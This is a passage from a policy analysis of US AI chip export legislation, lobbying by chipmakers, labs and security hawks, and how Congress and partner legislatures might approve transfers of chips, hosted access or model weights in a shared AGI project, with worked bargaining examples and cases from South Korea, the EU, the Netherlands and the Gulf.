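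Nvidia and AMD have the most to lose from the OVERWATCH Act. The ban could close off a market worth tens of billions of dollars as they introduce new generations of chips. The immediate loss is smaller because China has discouraged its companies from buying the H200. Roll Call reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 there and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in its latest quarter.

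Banks told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia reported spending about that much on all federal lobbying in 2025, so Banks may have attributed the whole year's spending to his bill. That total was still a large increase from 2024, when the company spent well under $1 million. Five million dollars is about five hours of Nvidia's recent sales in China, so the company could afford to spend far more if it thought money would decide the outcome.

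Nvidia also had the White House's support in 2025, so money was probably not the main reason it won. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued that China should run its AI on American chips so that Washington would keep some leverage and Chinese chipmakers would not capture the market. When a social media post described the OVERWATCH Act as an attack on the president's authority, he replied, "Correct." By July, however, the administration had not taken a public position on the three bills. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, presented his bill as a way to put Trump's own restrictions into law. Republicans could therefore vote to limit the president while saying they supported him.

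Opponents also tried to turn conservatives against the OVERWATCH Act. Over two days shortly before the committee vote in January, about a dozen conservative influencers criticized the bill online. Their posts used similar phrases, and two contained the same unusual typo. Several accounts had ties to a public relations firm that had run undisclosed paid campaigns before, according to the publication Model Republic. Mast accused Nvidia of paying for the posts, but Nvidia has not confirmed any connection, and nobody has publicly identified who paid. The campaign persuaded at most a few members of the committee.

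As the defense bill neared completion, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt argued for leaving out the chip measures, warning in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) that they could harm the American chip industry. By December even Huang seemed to have changed his position. Banks asked him why he now claimed to support a bill he had lobbied against, and Huang said he did not recall the comment. If so, his company may have expected to lose and preferred to help write the bill's details.

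AI laboratories are divided. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic is the notable exception among large AI companies, most of which belong to industry groups that oppose the bills. OpenAI and Google are members of the council that led the September letter, though members may not agree with everything the council writes. The laboratories compete with Chinese developers, who would benefit from better chips, so they can have both commercial and safety reasons to oppose chip sales to China. Anthropic and OpenAI each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, across all subjects.

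Cloud companies buy chips and rent out access to them, so their interests differ from Nvidia's. Microsoft publicly backed the GAIN AI Act, and Amazon reportedly supported it too. Both could have gained from a rule that put American buyers first when chips were scarce. Under the OVERWATCH Act, they could also build data centers abroad with fewer licenses, while foreign competitors would have to wait for the Commerce Department to decide whether to admit them. But Google's trade group opposed the Chip Security Act, so cloud companies do not support every part of the package.

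The security hawks include FDD Action and the conservative group American Compass, neither of which expects to make money from the controls. FDD Action argues that if China bought three million H200 chips in 2026, it would gain more computing power than it could produce by itself until 2028 or 2029. The January rule would have allowed fewer than a third as many chips, and actual sales were much lower still. The estimate shows what China could gain from unlimited sales, but it exaggerates the effect of the policy Trump adopted.

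The hawks lost in December 2025 but were close to winning a year later. They had built support in both parties before the Nvidia scandal, and the scandal made the company a poor advocate for its position. The table shows how the same groups might approach transfers to AGI partners. The last column is an inference from their interests in the chip debate.

| Group | What it could gain from the chip bills | How it has fared | What it might want in an AGI project |
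|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Easier exports to friendly countries, at the cost of sales to China | Won in 2025 with the White House's help; lost ground in 2026 | Paid exports to partners, with little tracking |
| AI laboratories | Weaker Chinese competitors | Anthropic close to success in 2026; most large AI companies' trade groups losing | Paid access to their models, without handing over the weights |
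| Cloud companies | More chips at home and fewer licenses abroad | Lost the GAIN AI Act; gained the trusted-company program in the January bill | Hosted access in their own data centers |
| Security hawks | Fewer American chips in China | Lost in 2025; close to success in 2026 | American ownership and strict checks on users |

All four groups could accept hosted access at the market price. They would find it harder to agree on free chips, which would need public money, or on model weights, which would mean taking a laboratory's most valuable property. Lobbying could therefore lead Congress to accept much larger transfers of hosted access than of weights.

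### Model weights have fewer rules than chips

The three bills now before Congress concern chips and the machines that make them. Such controls limit transfers of model weights only indirectly, by restricting the chips needed to run a model. They are less effective against rich allies, which can buy chips or already have them.

In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of model weights directly, as part of its rule on AI chips. The rule covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It required a license to export them to most of the world but exempted many transfers to companies based in 18 allied countries. The rule would have made close allies easier to include in an AGI project than other partners.

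In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the exemption for allies had almost no chance to operate. A president who wanted to share weights could see the lack of a rule as freedom to act, but a partner could reasonably fear that a new rule would block transfers of later versions.

Congress has considered a permanent law on AI exports. In May 2024 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 3 for the ENFORCE Act, which would have given the Commerce Department clearer authority to restrict exports of AI systems, but the full House never voted on it. Many of the legislators who supported this bill to strengthen the executive branch also supported the OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress challenge it, probably because they wanted to keep technology from China and, by 2026, no longer trusted the administration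 to do it.

That history makes it hard to predict how Congress would treat a transfer of model weights. Congress might give a president it trusted on China broad authority to share models with allies, but it might demand a vote even on a transfer to Britain if it thought the president was trading technology for commercial favors.

### What voters have told pollsters

Americans seem to prefer cooperating with allies on AI to working alone. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, about four in ten adults wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, while about one in seven wanted it to work alone. Many of the others had no opinion, which suggests that a campaign for or against a joint project could still sway many people.

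In a 2024 survey by the Program for Public Consultation, about three-quarters of respondents, including a majority of Republicans, favored creating an international agency to regulate large AI projects. The program gives people arguments on both sides before they answer, so its results may better reflect what voters would think after a debate than what they think now.

Neither survey asked people to approve a transfer. Someone can favor working with allies and still object to giving Japan free computing power, or support an international agency until it gains authority over American companies. As with foreign aid, support would probably depend on what people thought the project cost. A more useful survey would name the partner, what it would receive, who would pay and what the United States would get in return.

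Senators believe that voters want restrictions on chip sales to rivals. At the December hearing, Warren said she had never met an American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to have American AI. Her claim concerns an extreme case and does not settle whether voters would accept sales to Chinese companies with no military ties. But it helps explain why a transfer to a partner could quickly become unpopular if the chips turned up in China. Voters could find a single smuggling case easier to understand than the project's benefits.

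## Approval limits in partner countries

So far, the partner in the worked example accepts any deal that leaves it no worse off than it would be alone, but its parliament may want more. With a λ of 3.5, Congress approves a transfer of up to 10, and the partner needs at least 5 to break even. If the partner's parliament insists on a gain of 3, the transfer must be between 8 and 10. If it insists on 6, the transfer must be at least 11, which is more than Congress will approve. A parliament could therefore block the project by demanding only a fifth of the surplus of 30.

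Partners may also have to pay. Suppose that the partner receives a transfer, T, of model access and gives American companies a payment, P. Congress takes the incoming money at face value but still counts each unit it sends abroad as 3.5. The partner's parliament counts each unit it pays as 2. The deal passes in both countries if

95 − 3.5T + P ≥ 60, or equivalently T ≤ 10 + P/3.5, and

5 + T − 2P ≥ 10, or equivalently T ≥ 5 + 2P.

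Each unit the partner pays raises the transfer ceiling by less than a third of a unit but raises the minimum transfer the partner needs by two units. With a payment of 2, the transfer has to be between 9 and about 10.6. With a payment of 3, no deal can pass. The range narrows because each legislature gives extra weight to what its own side hands over, even though the payment does not reduce the two countries' combined gains.

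No parliament has voted on an AGI project, but several have recently had to decide what to give the United States. South Korea and the European Union were mostly seeking relief from tariffs, so their cases are better evidence of how legislatures handle an unwelcome promise than of how much they would want from a shared project.

### South Korea's $350 billion

In July 2025 South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, and President Trump agreed to a tariff of 15 percent on most Korean goods instead of the 25 percent he had threatened. The pledge was nearly a fifth of Korea's annual output. President Lee Jae Myung warned that paying it all in cash could cause a financial crisis. The terms the two governments signed in November limited the cash to $200 billion, with no more than $20 billion in any year, and set aside the other $150 billion for shipbuilding. Even the yearly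 limit is about 1 percent of Korea's output, roughly the share of its own output that the United States spent on the Marshall Plan.

Korea's opposition wanted the National Assembly to vote on the terms as a treaty. The government refused, arguing that ratification would legally bind Korea to a document that did not bind the United States. It asked instead for an ordinary law creating a state company to manage the money. The ruling party, which had a majority, introduced the bill in November 2025, and the United States responded by cutting the tariff on Korean cars.

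The bill then stalled, and in January 2026 Trump announced that he would raise tariffs on Korean cars and other goods back to 25 percent because the Assembly had not passed it. The Assembly set up a special committee in February and passed the bill in March. By then the Supreme Court had struck down many of Trump's tariffs, but the tariff on cars, one of Korea's main exports, was imposed under a different law and stayed in place.

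The state company opened in June (CNA 2026, *South Korea launches company to manage US$350 billion US investment pledge*). In September the government arranged to brief the National Assembly on the first project before it went ahead (The Korea Herald 2026, *Gov't to brief Nat'l Assembly on 1st US-bound investment project*). That month the prime minister, Han Seong-sook, said the investments had to be commercially viable and benefit both countries (Yi 2026, *PM stresses profitability of $350 bil. US investment pledge*).

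The first $2.4 billion of Korea's $350 billion US investment pledge, less than 1 percent of the total, is for a gas-fired power plant in Texas meant to support AI data centers. *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists* (Ko, 2026) also reports that Trump is pressing Korea to join a gas project in Alaska and has threatened higher tariffs, and that a US trade investigation of Korea could lead to more. *US pressing Seoul to expand investment beyond promised $350 billion* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that a Korean lawmaker said in September that Washington wanted more than the agreed amount. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and John Lee (2026), in *Seoul’s $350B US investment pledge faces a second set of rules*, expects the pledge to face new demands there.

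The Assembly delayed the deal by a few months but did not change its main terms. Trump's threat probably worked because it made having no deal worse for Korea. In the worked example, a threat that lowered the partner's outside option from 10 to 6 would reduce the transfer it needs from 5 to 1. But Korea faced further demands after it complied, and legislators who remember that may want stronger guarantees before they approve payments to an AGI project.

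### The conditions the European Parliament added

The EU made its deal with Trump in the same month as Korea. It accepted a 15 percent tariff on most of its exports and promised to remove its own tariffs on American industrial goods. In a joint statement that August, it also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to work toward American security standards for technology. The European Parliament and the member states both had to approve a law to make the tariff cuts, but nobody voted on the chip purchases because they were only a statement of intent.

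In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland, and the Parliament stopped work on the law. It paused again in February after the Supreme Court's ruling made the US commitments under the deal unclear. Trump then threatened to raise tariffs sharply if the EU had not carried out the deal by July 4 (Xinhua, *EU Parliament approves EU-U.S. trade deal legislation*, 2026). The Parliament approved the main law on June 16 by 440 votes to 151, with 50 abstentions (European Parliament, *EU-US trade*, 2026). The member states approved it nine days later (The Straits Times, *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline*, 2026).

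The European Parliament kept the tariff cuts but made them easier to withdraw. The cuts expire at the end of 2029 unless the EU renews them, and the EU can suspend them earlier if the United States breaks its commitments or disrupts trade and investment. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also suspend them if American tariffs on European steel goods still exceed 15 percent at the end of 2026, according to *EU Parliament Approves US Trade Deal with Tariff Cuts* (2026).

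In Putnam's theory, an amendment normally reopens the talks. The Parliament avoided this by leaving US obligations unchanged and limiting how long, and under what conditions, the EU would meet its own. Washington accepted the result, perhaps because it got the tariff cuts it wanted by the deadline.

The conditions have not secured the American side of the deal. In July the EU was preparing to accept new American tariffs when the existing ones lapsed (Euronews, *EU set to bow to fresh US tariffs after current regime lapses*, 2026). In November the Commission told Washington to keep to the 15 percent limit and rejected American complaints about European overcapacity (Gaveas, *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ*, 2026). By December 1 Trump was threatening further tariffs, and American duties on steel and aluminum had reached as much as 50 percent (Euronews, *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?*,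 2026). The Commission will soon have to decide whether to use its right to suspend.

A parliament could attach similar conditions to an AGI agreement, such as an expiry date and the right to stop paying if access to the model ended. But the EU can restore a tariff in weeks, so a right to withdraw is much more useful to it than to a country that has closed its AI program.

### Dutch and Japanese responses to the MATCH Act

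The MATCH Act demands that allies adopt American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. The Dutch have the most to lose, because China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue last year. In June 2026 the Dutch foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to discuss the bill and came away irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

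The Dutch government objects most to the bill's reach beyond American borders. Its foreign ministry said in November that each country should set its own export rules and that such measures were "unacceptable between partners", as Stanciuc reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). The Netherlands had already limited exports of some older ASML machines in 2023, at American urging, and ASML has never shipped its most advanced machines to China. So the Dutch were willing to restrict sales when their own ministers wrote the rules. But ASML would also lose money under the bill, and the government may be emphasizing sovereignty partly because it is a more acceptable objection than lost revenue.

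On November 26 the lower house of the Dutch parliament called on the US Congress not to pass the MATCH Act in its current form (Nieuws.nl, *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen*, 2026). A week later it decided to write directly to American legislators, which Nieuws.nl described as an unusual step for a parliament (*Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen*, 2026). Its members argued that Washington could undermine the technological lead it wanted to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). ASML's finance chief has similarly argued that limits on sales would push Chinese companies to develop their own machines faster.

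Prime Minister Rob Jetten, beside French president Emmanuel Macron, called the bill "extremely unwise." On December 4 he said his cabinet would write to Congress too (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*, 2026). Putnam considers such lobbying a normal part of two-level games, and mentions Japanese officials who visit Capitol Hill to loosen the limits on an American president. The Dutch wrote while congressional leaders were settling the final text of the defense bill, and it is too early to know whether the letter changed anything.

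The Schelling conjecture implies that a united parliament should help Jetten resist American demands. That unity also makes it harder for him to give in, because if he accepted the same restrictions in return for a place in an AGI project, he would have to explain to parliament why he had agreed to something they had both opposed.

Japan's government does not seem to have protested publicly against the bill, unlike the Dutch, although the bill would apply to Japanese companies and the country's largest equipment maker, Tokyo Electron, has sold a great deal to China. In 2023 Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment by ministerial order, without a new law. It may prefer to negotiate privately again. Its silence is weak evidence that it would accept American terms, because Japanese governments often seek a broad consensus before they act. Putnam thinks this habit shrinks Japan's win-set,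 and a foreign negotiator might not discover the objections until late.

### What partner publics may refuse in an AGI project

Hosted access may be easy to approve in Washington, but it could be among the hardest transfers to defend in a partner country. Voters there may not want hospitals, ministries or armed forces to depend on a system that a foreign president can switch off. In March 2025 the Dutch lower house urged the government to reduce its dependence on American cloud companies.

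Two months later, news reports said that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but whatever happened, the story gave opponents of American systems a simple example to use. The Hague Insider reported that in December 2026 the Dutch foreign minister was still appealing to other countries to protect the court from American sanctions.

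If the partner's parliament valued the 23 units of hosted access in the earlier example at a fifth of their face value, it would consider them worth less than 5 and would refuse even the largest offer Congress could make.

Voters could also object to their taxes going to American companies that are among the richest in the world, especially if those companies are fighting their government over regulation. At the event where Han discussed the $350 billion, she also rejected claims that Korea was discriminating against Coupang, an online retailer with its headquarters in the United States. In Europe, the vote on the trade deal left open whether the EU's rules for large technology platforms would survive American pressure (Stan 2026, *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*). A parliament might worry that an AGI agreement would also lead to demands to relax those rules.

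A country could also approve the agreement and then fail to provide a site. Meta planned a very large data center in the Dutch town of Zeewolde, and the town council approved it in 2021. In March 2022, a local party that opposed the plan won the town's election. The Dutch Senate also objected to selling state land for the project, and Meta gave it up that summer. In Ireland, data centers used more than a fifth of the country's electricity in 2024, and for several years the grid operator largely stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. Under Putnam's broad definition of ratification, a town council or grid operator that rejects a site is refusing to ratify part of the agreement.

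Some places would compete for a data center because of the jobs and tax revenue, and a partner might want one on its own soil to avoid depending entirely on the United States. But a partner that insists on domestic control may have to find a town willing to accept the buildings and power lines.

These objections are inferred from disputes over trade, cloud services and ordinary data centers. People might accept more dependence if AGI could cure diseases or protect them from attack, and less if they thought it could escape human control.

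### Leaders without competitive elections

A leader who doesn't face competitive elections still needs the cooperation of people who could remove him or refuse to carry out an agreement, such as generals, party leaders, relatives or the security services. Putnam therefore counts their consent as ratification, including that of the Japanese military in 1930. He also cites the failure of Britain and Argentina, then a military dictatorship, to agree on the Falklands. In the 1980s, the American and Iranian governments held secret talks in which, by his account, both seem to have wanted to trade arms for hostages. The talks collapsed as soon as they became public, without a formal vote in either country.

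The way dictators lose power also suggests that most have something to fear from people close to them. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Government insiders removed 205 of them, while popular uprisings removed 32. A ruler who gave up a national AI program might therefore worry more about his generals than about protesters. The count does not show how often a foreign agreement led to a coup, so it cannot measure how much the threat of removal limits what rulers can agree to in any particular deal.

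In a 2008 study of whether dictatorships' threats are believable, the political scientist Jessica Weeks found that dictatorships whose party or military elites could punish the leader did about as well as democracies at making other countries back down. Dictatorships under a leader's highly personal control did worse. Critics have objected that many of the disputes in the data involved no clear threat. The study concerns military crises, but its logic could also apply to an AGI project, since a leader whose colleagues can remove him has a more believable reason to refuse a bad deal.

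Outsiders usually cannot check such a claim. A partner can count votes in the Dutch parliament but cannot attend a meeting of China's Politburo. Putnam therefore expects diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship to have a harder time than diplomats from a democracy arguing that pressure at home rules out a concession. He quotes a Yugoslav negotiator who said that Tito's government "can always influence public opinion if it wants to".

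Some rulers argue that making a deal would put them in danger at home. In 2024 Politico reported that Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, had told members of Congress that he was risking his life by pursuing a deal with the United States and Israel. He mentioned Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president whom Islamist soldiers killed in 1981 after he made peace with Israel. Saudi Arabia wanted American security guarantees and nuclear technology, so the crown prince had a reason to exaggerate the danger, but it may have been real.

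Governments can also control how much public anger foreigners see. China allowed large protests after American planes bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but it prevented them after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in 2001. A Chinese negotiator could therefore cite protests as a limit on concessions in one dispute without facing that limit in another.

The Gulf monarchies are the most likely AGI partners of this kind. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to host a very large AI campus with American companies and to invest in the United States. The Emirates' partly elected national council is advisory and could not block the deal, but the country still waited months for American export licenses.

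A ruler who can approve a deal alone may accept a smaller transfer than a democracy would. If Congress set a transfer ceiling of 7, he could join for 5, while a democracy whose parliament insisted on a gain of 3 would need 8 and could not join. But the ruler could also leave the project quickly, and Congress might trust him less with the technology. If that distrust raised the pivotal legislator's λ to 8, the ceiling for his country would be about 4.4, less than the 5 he needs.

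## Transfers designed to win approval

Congress may accept more of one kind of transfer than of another, so a president who cannot get it to approve enough cash can try to make up the difference with a different kind of transfer.

### Separate ceilings

In the worked example, suppose that Congress will appropriate at most 3 units of cash. The partner needs 5, so cash alone is not enough. But American cloud companies can also provide up to 7 units of hosted access. The partner values each of these at only 0.6, because it does not control the chips and could lose the use of them. The package is then worth

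3 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.2,

which is 2.2 more than the partner needs.

Anyone who votes on the whole package must still find it acceptable. A legislator who counts each unit of cash as a cost of 3.5 and each unit of hosted access as a cost of 1.5 puts the total at 21. She would vote for the package because she thinks the country gains 35 from the project before any transfer. But if the appropriators who limited the cash to 3 units also controlled hosted access, and saw it as disguised foreign aid, the partner might get only the 3 units of cash.

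Replacing cash with access wastes 2.8 of the 30 units of surplus, because the leading state gives up 7 units of computing that are worth only 4.2 to the partner. The package also leaves little margin. A partner whose parliament insisted on a gain of 3 would need 8 units, and would join only if it valued each unit of access at about 0.71 or more.

### Hosted access in place of hardware

IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that exports to countries that are not close allies take the form of cloud services run by American companies. The provider can revoke access, check who its customers are, and start quickly from existing data centers. IFP also counts "long-term dependence on American infrastructure" as a commercial advantage, though a partner would probably see it as a drawback.

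Federal rules already favor this kind of transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule issued in November, requires a license to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data center in Brazil with chips that a Brazilian company would need a license to buy. The trusted-provider exemption in the AI OVERWATCH Act favors American owners in the same way.

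The partner loses control over whether the service continues. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

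The government was reportedly concerned that users could get around the models' safety controls. It lifted the order after 18 days, having first let a group of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

The allies lost access although they had done nothing to provoke the order. If a similar episode led the partner in the example to value hosted access at 0.25 instead of 0.6, the package would be worth only 4.75 and the partner would refuse it.

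One reply is that cutoffs are hard to sustain. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy in Focus, argues that the June order showed this, because comparable models remained available elsewhere. But the administration got additional safeguards from Anthropic before it gave way. The reply is weakest for a project like MAGIC, whose members would have closed the rival programs that could supply a substitute.

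The provider can also make access more valuable to the partner. IFP suggests building data centers in the partner's country, giving the partner tools to test the models itself, and using confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. If these measures raised the value of each unit to 0.75, the package would be worth 8.25, enough for the parliament that insists on 8. But they do more to prevent spying than a shutdown. A partner that feared a shutdown might ask for a sealed copy of the model weights to open if its access ended, and Congress would probably treat that as a transfer of weights.

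### Private contracts and the Gulf chip deals

A president does not need an appropriation if a private company sells the partner what it wants and the government only has to permit the sale. In May 2025 President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and announced several AI deals of this kind, none of which Congress voted on. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers in the Emirates. The Emirates also promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as their own.

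Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department had issued the first licenses for Nvidia's sales only after the Emirates made firm plans for matching investments in the United States. In November the department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each. G42's limit was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year it would have received under the preliminary agreement.

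The buyers also paid for the chips, so the transfer was only the difference between what the chips were worth to them and what they paid. If a partner pays 8 units for chips worth 10 to it, the transfer is 2. The Gulf governments had plenty of money but could not get the chips without permission, so the permission was valuable. A country giving up its own AI program would want a discount as well as permission, and either Congress or the company would have to pay for the discount.

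Such deals are also slow to negotiate. American officials spent a year on the Emirati agreements before Trump's visit, according to IFP, which doubts that they could do the same for dozens of countries. Negotiating with a handful of rich partners in an AGI project would be easier.

### The American AI Exports Program

Trump set up a more general version by executive order in July 2025. Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, models, security and applications, and the government promotes the ones it selects. The program's website describes the selected packages as a "menu" for foreign buyers.

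Companies submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November 2026 the department chose the first 33 packages and said it would take applications for specific deals starting November 30, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). Selected companies get priority in license reviews, diplomatic help and referrals to government lenders, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026). Companies from allied countries can join the groups, which could give a partner's industry a share of the business.

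The two likely lenders, the US International Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank, have about $305 billion in authority over six years for projects of every kind, by IFP's estimate. The largest American cloud companies expected to invest more than twice that in AI in 2026 alone. Congress has already authorized the lending, so a president could direct some of it to an AGI partner without a new vote. But the partner would have to repay a loan. IFP also wants the money to go to countries where American and Chinese companies are competing for influence, such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, rather than to markets like the European Union where American companies are already strong. Under that approach, the most likely AGI partners would have the lowest priority.

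Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the AI Exports Program to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Leicht, in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, writes that private incentives alone give importing countries "unstable access for incidentally profitable areas". Companies may have little reason to serve a partner's public research, schools or national security agencies, the users a government would care about most in an AGI agreement.

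A transfer that needs no appropriation can still draw criticism at home. In a comment to the Commerce Department, FDD (2025), a security-minded research group, pointed to China's AI investments in the Gulf and urged the department to put close allies first. A year later, the department imposed the new license requirements on Brazil and Indonesia, two of the countries that IFP had wanted it to win over, in the same week that it chose its first packages.

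### Delivering in stages

Staging a transfer limits what each side can lose if the other breaks its word. The partner in the example gives up 5 units by joining. It could close its AI program in five steps, giving up 1 unit in each step and receiving 2 units after it. If the transfers stopped, the partner would never be more than 1 unit worse off than if it had stayed out. For a legislator who fears that the partner will take the transfer and leave, only 2 units would be at risk at any time, instead of 10.

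The United States tried this with North Korea in 1994. Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its plutonium program in return for 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and two nuclear power reactors less suited to producing material for bombs. It would not get the reactors' key parts until inspectors had accounted for its past nuclear work. South Korea and Japan agreed to pay most of the reactors' cost, so Congress had to fund little more than the oil.

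Congress still attached conditions to the money, and the oil often arrived late. The reactors fell years behind schedule. In late 2002, American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium program. The United States and its partners then stopped sending the oil, and North Korea soon restarted its plutonium reactor. It could do so because it had frozen the reactor but not yet dismantled it.

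An ally would face less suspicion than North Korea did, but it would have to wait longest for the most valuable part of the transfer, and each new stage would give Congress another chance to refuse. AI programs may also be hard to close in equal steps. If the best researchers leave when the first laboratory shuts, the partner could lose most of its program at the start.

### Spending the partner's share in the United States

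The Marshall Plan and the 2024 Ukraine bill both sent much of their money to American producers. Even Israel must spend more of its aid on American goods under a 2016 agreement, which promised it $38 billion in military aid over ten years. Israel had been allowed to spend about a quarter of its annual grant on its own arms industry, but the agreement phases this out by 2028, after which Israel must spend the whole grant on American equipment.

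A partner that must spend the transfer in the United States loses business for its own companies and the freedom to look for a better price. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has estimated that such conditions raise the cost of aid goods by 15 to 30 percent. The partner may still be better off. Suppose the condition lowers the pivotal legislator's λ (the weight she gives each unit transferred) from 3.5 to 2.5. The ceiling on the transfer then rises from 10 to 14 units, and even at prices 20 percent higher, 14 units buy as much as 11.7 would have bought elsewhere.

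Supporters of AI exports already promise jobs at home. The Department of Commerce says its program will support "high-value U.S. jobs", and America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* predicts that exports will bring manufacturing back. Job gains may be harder to show for AI than for weapons, because factories in Taiwan make most of the best chips and a data center in the partner's country employs few Americans. Building the partner's data center in Ohio would create jobs in the United States, but it would also make the partner more dependent on Washington.

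### Compensating the losers at home

A president can also compensate people who would otherwise oppose the deal, as Carter did with public works during the fight over the Panama Canal treaties. In the example, a legislator with a λ of 3.5 counts a transfer of 12 as a cost of 42, which is 7 more than the 35 she thinks the country gains. A project worth 7 to her district would make up the difference.

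The longest-running American attempt to win approval through transfers is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which gives money and retraining to workers who lose their jobs to imports. President Kennedy proposed it in 1962 to help win labor unions' support for cutting tariffs. The conditions were so strict that the government approved no group of workers until 1969, by which time the unions were turning against free trade. Congress loosened the rules in 1974. In 2022 it let the program lapse for newly laid-off workers, while the trade agreements that the program had helped to pass remained in force.

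Compensation can also give opponents of a deal something to block. In 2015 House leaders tied an extension of the program to the president's authority to negotiate trade deals. Many Democrats who liked the program voted against it to stop the trade deals, and the extension failed by 302 votes to 126. Leaders then separated the two measures and passed both within two weeks.

The partner loses nothing from this method at first. But if the compensation stops, its recipients have a reason to turn against the transfers too. In an AGI project, the most powerful losers might be the shareholders of the company that owns the model, and public works would not be enough for them. The project would probably have to pay the company a license fee, and the president would have to go back to Congress for the money.

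### Linking issues: the Bonn summit of 1978

A foreign government's concessions can sometimes make a deal easier to approve than any domestic payment could. Putnam built his theory around a case in which this happened in several countries at once.

In the mid-1970s the world economy was recovering slowly from the first oil shock. The Carter administration wanted West Germany and Japan to spend more and cut taxes, so that their growth would help other countries grow. The Germans and Japanese replied that careful managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts. They complained in turn that America imported too much oil, which price controls encouraged by keeping American oil cheap. Carter's energy program was stuck in Congress.

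At the Bonn summit in July 1978, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt promised a stimulus worth 1 percent of Germany's national product. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth in Japan. Carter promised to free American oil prices by the end of 1980. France and Britain agreed to the Tokyo Round of trade talks.

Each of the three main promises already had supporters inside the government that made it, but those supporters had been losing the argument. In Germany, officials in Chancellor Schmidt's office and the economics ministry wanted a stimulus, as did his party and the trade unions. The finance ministry, the central bank, business and a smaller coalition party opposed it. Schmidt acted reluctant in public and "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately favored.

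In Japan, the trade ministry and business groups used American pressure against the finance ministry. One finance official attributed the result 70 percent to foreign pressure and 30 percent to internal politics, while a trade official guessed it was half and half. American negotiators sometimes invited foreign governments to press Washington harder on oil.

Putnam uses the term "synergistic linkage" for an international deal that can win over legislators by adding an option they did not have before, without changing their preferences. Suppose that most legislators oppose higher oil prices, but some of them would accept higher prices in return for more export jobs. No bargain within Congress can produce those jobs, because they depend on growth in Germany and Japan, but an international deal can.

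Germany and Japan acted more than six months before Carter did, and the agreement did not protect them if he backed out. In April 1979 he decided to free oil prices gradually, with full decontrol by October 1981, which was after the next election and later than he had promised. Officials on both sides of the debate within his administration agreed that the Bonn promise had been central to the decision.

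But Carter did not need to win a vote to lift the controls, because a 1975 law let the president do so himself from mid-1979. They were also due to expire in the autumn of 1981. Bonn is therefore better evidence that foreign concessions can settle an argument inside a government than that they can win over a legislature. Economists have since disagreed about whether the policies were wise.

For an AGI project, the most useful concession would be one that American legislators value highly and that the partner loses little by making. Suppose that a partner loses 1 unit by promising to restrict its sales to China, and that the promise is worth 7 units to the pivotal legislator. The transfer ceiling then rises from 10 to 12, much more than it would with a cash payment of 1 unit.

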